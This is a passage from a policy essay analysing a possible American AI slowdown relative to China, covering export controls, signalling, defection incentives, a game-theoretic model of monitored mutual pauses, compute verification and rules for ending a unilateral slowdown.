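Recent events count somewhat against this argument. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November. Xi still reached the agreement on military AI with Trump three days later. But that agreement required China to give up very little. A real slowdown would require it to give up much more, so Beijing could easily refuse one even though it accepted the agreement.

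Controls also reduce what China can do if it refuses to slow down. In a slowdown of a few months, this reduction probably matters more than the controls' effect on Chinese goodwill, because China is unlikely to agree to a matching slowdown that quickly. Chinese cooperation matters more over the year or two that Amodei wants, and he has written that global pacing will require it.

### Whether an American slowdown would reassure or tempt

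An American slowdown would reassure Chinese leaders if they are racing mainly because they fear being left behind, but it would tempt them to press ahead if they are racing because they want to lead. Their public statements can't establish which is true, because a government that planned to overtake a slower rival would be unlikely to announce it.

Chinese commentators' statements so far suggest that restraint alone would not reassure them. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Qi's experts explained the call for a slowdown the same way. People who see an offer to talk as a sign of weakness may also see an actual slowdown that way.

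A slowdown that requires the United States to give something up should be more convincing than an essay. China could see that American companies had slowed down, but it would have to guess whether they would stay slow once Chinese companies had done the same. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese analysts see a 40% chance that the United States sincerely wants mutual restraint and a 60% chance that it only wants to stay ahead. They expect a sincere United States to accept such a slowdown half the time and an insincere one to do so 10% of the time. If they then see the slowdown happen, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the United States is sincere to 77%, which is above the two-thirds the trust game requires.

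Export controls weaken this signal. If they keep China so far behind that slowing down costs the United States almost nothing, an insincere United States might slow down 40% of the time. The same slowdown would then raise the chance that the United States is sincere only to 45%.

Anthropic's six-week delay can't test any of this because it is too small and too hard for outsiders to check. A law that visibly slowed every American developer would be a better test.

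The United States could make the offer more attractive by promising to relax some chip controls if China accepted limits that outsiders could verify. China would gain more from mutual restraint, and a country that only wanted to stay ahead would be reluctant to make that promise. Amodei's plan doesn't include one, which is understandable, since China could use any extra chips to speed up if it later broke the agreement.

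## How a defection would change the trade-off

An agreement with China would let the United States slow down for longer, if both countries kept it. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% global probability of catastrophe, only two points lower than if the leader pauses alone. But the follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months, whereas a mutual pause could last longer. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%. If the danger continues until both countries finish, however, the probability is still 79% after a 24-month mutual pause.

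A party defects when it breaks a commitment to hold back, openly or in secret. China has made no such commitment, so it would not be defecting if it raced while American companies slowed down, and American officials should expect it to race from the start. A defection does different damage because it upsets a plan that relied on another party's restraint.

### Who can defect, and what it costs

| Who stops holding back | What is lost | How fast |
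|---|---|---|
| An American company | Time for safety work, but not the lead over China | Within months |
| An allied government | Part of China's chip shortage | Almost at once for rented chips, years for chipmaking machines |
| China, secretly, after an agreement | The American lead | About 6 to 12 months in Gan's main example |
| The United States | Time for safety work, and China's reason to hold back | Faster the longer the pause has lasted |

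American companies have promised very little so far. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits. They commit only to meeting regularly to set standards. A signatory that sped up development would not be defecting, because it never promised to go slowly.

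Suppose instead that a binding rule held every American company to half speed and one of them ignored it. After six months, that company would be three months of full-speed progress ahead of an equal competitor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six months of cheating could therefore turn one of several equals into the clear leader, and the others would want to follow. AI Futures Project warns that under a voluntary scheme, a single company's defection could send everybody back to racing. An American company's defection would increase the American lead over China, so the government could punish the company without worrying that the slowdown had become too dangerous to continue.

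The United States could also defect, by resuming at full speed after promising China that it would not. It could then advance very quickly, because its chips would have kept accumulating during the pause. In Gan's model, the leader normally needs 18 months to cover the modelled distance. By the same formulas, it needs about 11 months after a 12-month pause and 3.6 months after a 36-month pause. After the longer pause, the dangerous second half of the distance would take about 24 days instead of the usual three months. Three years of safety research would offset some of the danger, but people would have very little time to react to a surprise.

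AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder". For an international agreement, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both countries would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed. It considers this less important for a slowdown by one country, which would be shorter and leave less compute unused.

### The agreement game

The most dangerous case for the United States is a secret Chinese defection, because it makes a mutual pause unilateral without American officials knowing. Gan uses a game to work out when monitoring could prevent this. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. The table gives the payoffs before subtracting the cost of monitoring, with the American payoff first.

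| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| United States advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from a few simple assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs follow:

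- Mutual pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Contested race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

These payoffs are illustrative. Gan writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates below show how an agreement might behave but do not predict how long a real one would last.

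Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does, so both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring changes this only if it meets two conditions.

It must be strong enough to deter. If the compliant country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5, the same as cooperating. The chance of discovery depends on m, the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and on w, the response window in months:

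chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

To reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so the average wait for a finding can be at most 31 months.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In the example, monitoring reduces the value of cooperation to each country by 27 × m. Before that reduction, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each of them, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that limit, the window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.9 months, for deterrence to work. An agreement with a shorter window fails because it needs more monitoring than either country would accept.

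A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive, but many governments would find it too low, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on catching 90% of breakouts within 12 months would need an m of about 0.19, which would cost 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even monitoring that costs less than that gain doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

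### Why the response window shrinks

During a mutual pause, neither country's best model improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example compute doubles every six months, so a secret Chinese programme that began two years into the pause would have 16 times as much compute as one that began on the first day. Its own research would start four times as fast, because quadrupling compute only doubles research speed in Gan's model. The help from studying American models would not speed up, so the time needed to catch up would fall by about half instead of three quarters.

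| Months into the pause | Months China needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Cooperation after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still accept the monitoring at month 18 but refuse it at month 24. The switch would come at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the critical 6.9 months.

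A promise to detect cheating "within a year" would therefore become useless as the pause went on. If China began cheating 12 months into the pause and inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but China would have caught up more than a month before the discovery. Inspectors would have to detect cheating faster every year, even if nothing visible had changed.

The US lead still shrinks much more slowly in a mutual pause than in a unilateral halt. After six months, China would need 10.3 months to catch up if both countries had paused, but six months if only the United States had stopped.

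A short pause can avoid part of the problem. If it is due to end before China could catch up, a secret Chinese programme can't overtake the United States even if nobody discovers it. Two governments that distrust each other might start with six months and renew only after inspections.

### What would make an agreement last longer

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
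|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The United States needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The United States needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| China's own research is 27% as fast as America's, instead of 13% | 8.0 |
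| China's own research is 42% as fast | 2.5 |
| China has as much compute as the United States | Never |

Cheaper monitoring adds the most time. The game covers a 36-month pause, but a breakout after month 31.8 would fail because the scheduled restart would come too soon. Halving the cost of monitoring is therefore enough to protect the whole pause. This supports speeding up work on verification technology before any agreement is reached. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends doing so. The Institute for Progress also wants the government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

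Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, global risk falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Reducing the game's 10% chance of catastrophe by the same proportion raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

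The rows on Chinese research are discouraging. The Institute for Progress's compute estimate implies that Chinese research is about a quarter as fast as American research, which is close to the row where cooperation ends at month eight. If China had equal compute but were still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. That would be too little time for an agreement to start unless monitoring cost about half as much.

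When two countries have equally good models, whichever cheats takes the lead at once, so an agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not enough to win. Cooperation would be possible until month 12.4 if winning took a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never be possible if six months' worth were enough.

Chip controls have two opposing effects on an agreement. They keep China's research slow, which lengthens the response window. But they could also raise the American share of control after a contested race, so China would gain less by cooperating. If that share rises from 50% to 55% and nothing else changes, cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Gan doesn't model the two effects together, so it is unclear which is larger.

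In AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement, the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, which is long enough for a lot of compute to accumulate. They could limit this by capping chip production during the pause, but a cap would be expensive for chipmakers and for everyone who uses existing AI.

### When restarting is a credible answer

Deterrence also requires that a country would restart development if it discovered a breakout. It would then have to choose between joining a dangerous race and letting the rival win. Restarting is worthwhile if the strategic value it recovers exceeds the added cost and danger.

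In the main example, the threat to restart is credible. A country that restarts has a 60% chance of surviving the race and getting a half share of control, worth 2, so it recovers 1.2 on average. It spends an extra 0.6 on development and loses another 0.2 because the chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 40%. These losses total 0.8, which is less than the 1.2 it recovers.

But these risks are much lower than those in Gan's simulations, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level the recovered value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development cost alone. A country that believed the 80% figure would rather wait than race, so its rival could cheat without fearing a response. The threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. At the original monitoring cost,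 cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

If AI is less dangerous, restarting is more credible but an agreement is worth less. When the leader's own risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation lasts only a few days, or about five months if monitoring costs half as much.

During the first six months of the high-risk case, Washington would need a punishment that did not require it to race. For example, it could cut off access to rented chips or sanction the companies involved. Gan's game doesn't include such measures, but they might deter cheating better than a restart because they would slow the cheater down instead of adding a second racer.

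The game also leaves out false alarms and treats being overtaken as decisive. In the full simulation, however, an overtaken leader can still finish first, so deterring a secret Chinese advance in this way is worthwhile only if China could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage.

### What inspectors could find

The chance of discovery depends mainly on how well a country can hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be feasible. Inspectors can shut down a known site if necessary, and governments could track each of the most advanced chips from the factory because so few companies make them.

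Hidden sites are harder to detect. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

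At the rate assumed earlier for H200s, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and one with 100,000 would need about 29. The smaller site might be too slow to exploit a seven-month response window, but the larger one would not be. Better algorithms will reduce the number of chips required.

A stricter limit would be harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training and track chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed that in about a month, and it looks much like an ordinary building from above.

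Research is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody could reliably find every cluster of that size. But testing whether an idea works in a large model takes far more compute, and only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research. Scher therefore relies heavily on people, and his 28 methods include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors who work full-time inside companies, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could also test models for improvements that the declared research does not explain. These methods will become less useful as AI systems replace human researchers, since a copied AI can't seek asylum in another country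 as a human whistleblower could.

Inspections also reveal secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that satellites can count missiles but can't show how fast AI is improving itself, because a data centre where AI is training its successor looks like one answering ordinary questions.

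Someone inside the data centre could tell the difference, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. China's current rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Thezvi reports that even in the United States, companies have given evaluators less access than they promised. If a company that volunteered for inspection still protects its secrets from American evaluators, a Chinese company would probably protect its own at least as carefully from foreign ones.

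Researchers in the two countries have at least begun to discuss this together. In November, a group including Chinese and Western scholars published a study of what verification could and could not do (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

War on the Rocks describes a more modest deal in which each country would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, with no limits on what either could train. This could be especially useful to the United States if it were slowing down alone. China would not have to slow down, but American officials would have more warning before it caught up. But the leading country would also have to declare its runs, and a government that expected its lead to be decisive would not want to warn its rival.

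### When a unilateral slowdown should end

Without an agreement, American officials have no Chinese promise to verify, so they need to watch for events that make the slowdown more dangerous or less necessary.

| Event | How officials could notice it | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models close much of the gap on several private tests | Testing released models, intelligence on unreleased ones | Speed up in steps |
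| One Chinese project gains far more compute | Satellite images, chip sales, electricity use | Speed up before the gap narrows |
| Someone steals the best American weights | Network records, a suspiciously similar Chinese model | Fix the leak and return to full speed |
| An American company breaks the rules | Evaluators, whistleblowers, compute records | Punish the company and continue |
| China accepts similar limits | Inspections | Extend the slowdown |
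| American models pass safety tests set in advance | Outside evaluators | Relax the limits |

Compute deserves more attention in most discussions of the lead. A new Chinese data centre could let China catch up sooner, and this effect begins months before any test score changes. A large data centre is also relatively easy to spot if nobody is hiding it.

A rule based on a single published benchmark would work badly. The lag that Raschka measured grew from 64 days in early November to 93 a month later, although neither model had changed. A rule that ended the slowdown whenever the lag fell below 90 days would have ended it in November, though the lag was back above 90 a month later. Averaging several tests over several months would avoid this but take longer to show a real change.

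Officials would also have to allow for false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given month that China has begun an all-out secret effort. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect such an effort half the time, but would raise a false alarm in 5% of months without one. After one alarm, the chance that the effort is real is only 17%. After a second, independent alarm, it is 67%. It would make sense to prepare to speed up after the first alarm, and to speed up after the second.

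That kind of gradual response is easier from half speed than from a complete stop, because the researchers and training runs are already in place. In Gan's game, each month of delay in restarting shortens a mutual pause by about four months, so a government planning a pause would benefit from practising how to end it.

The slowdown also needs a condition for ending that doesn't depend on China. Fist and colleagues would set thresholds in advance for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and would move resources away from the riskiest work only once those thresholds were crossed. Tests for ending a slowdown could be set in advance too. Without them, supporters could keep asking for another six months. Opponents already have a similar option, because they can always ask for a larger lead.

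### Whether to announce the restart rule

AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could respond to Chinese regulation with similar regulation and relax its own limits if China accelerated. Announcing this rule might deter China from accelerating by removing the benefit of doing so.

In the previous section's example from the game by Roussel and colleagues, the follower gets 0.10 by racing while the leader pauses, 0.05 by joining the pause and −0.26 if both race. It races because it expects the leader to stay paused. If it thought the leader was more than about 15% likely to respond by racing, it would do better to pause, so the leader's threat to race can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out.

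But the leader in this example would not want to carry out its threat, because it gets 0.76 if it stays paused and 0.51 if it races. In Gan's game, by contrast, a country that waits loses all control of the technology, so it prefers to restart. The threat is therefore hardest to believe when it comes from a leader with a comfortable lead and a strong fear of losing control. An automatic rule written into law would be more convincing than a president's warning, though Congress could still repeal it.

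An announced rule could also make a slowdown easier to accept at home. Bessent and Trump object that China would overtake a slower United States, and a law that let companies return to full speed before that happened would answer much of their objection.

One argument against announcing the rule is that, if ordinary Chinese progress could set off an American sprint, Beijing would see it as an order to stay behind. The *Global Times* has already called the pacing proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the rule were announced, Chinese leaders might build up compute before it could take effect.

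The rule could also encourage secrecy. Chinese companies now publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets American officials track their progress unusually well. If publishing a strong model could restart a race, the Chinese government might tell companies to keep such models private. American companies that wanted the slowdown to end would also have a reason to exaggerate what Chinese models could do.

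The best compromise is probably to announce what kinds of events would trigger a response, but not the exact thresholds. The rule should depend on signs of an all-out effort, such as a hidden data centre or a sudden concentration of chips, so that an ordinary release from Moonshot or Alibaba doesn't trigger it. It should also reward restraint, for example with a longer American slowdown if China let inspectors confirm one of its own. This would give a Chinese government that mainly feared being left behind a way to avoid the race, and would warn one that wanted to overtake the United States that Washington was watching for an attempt.
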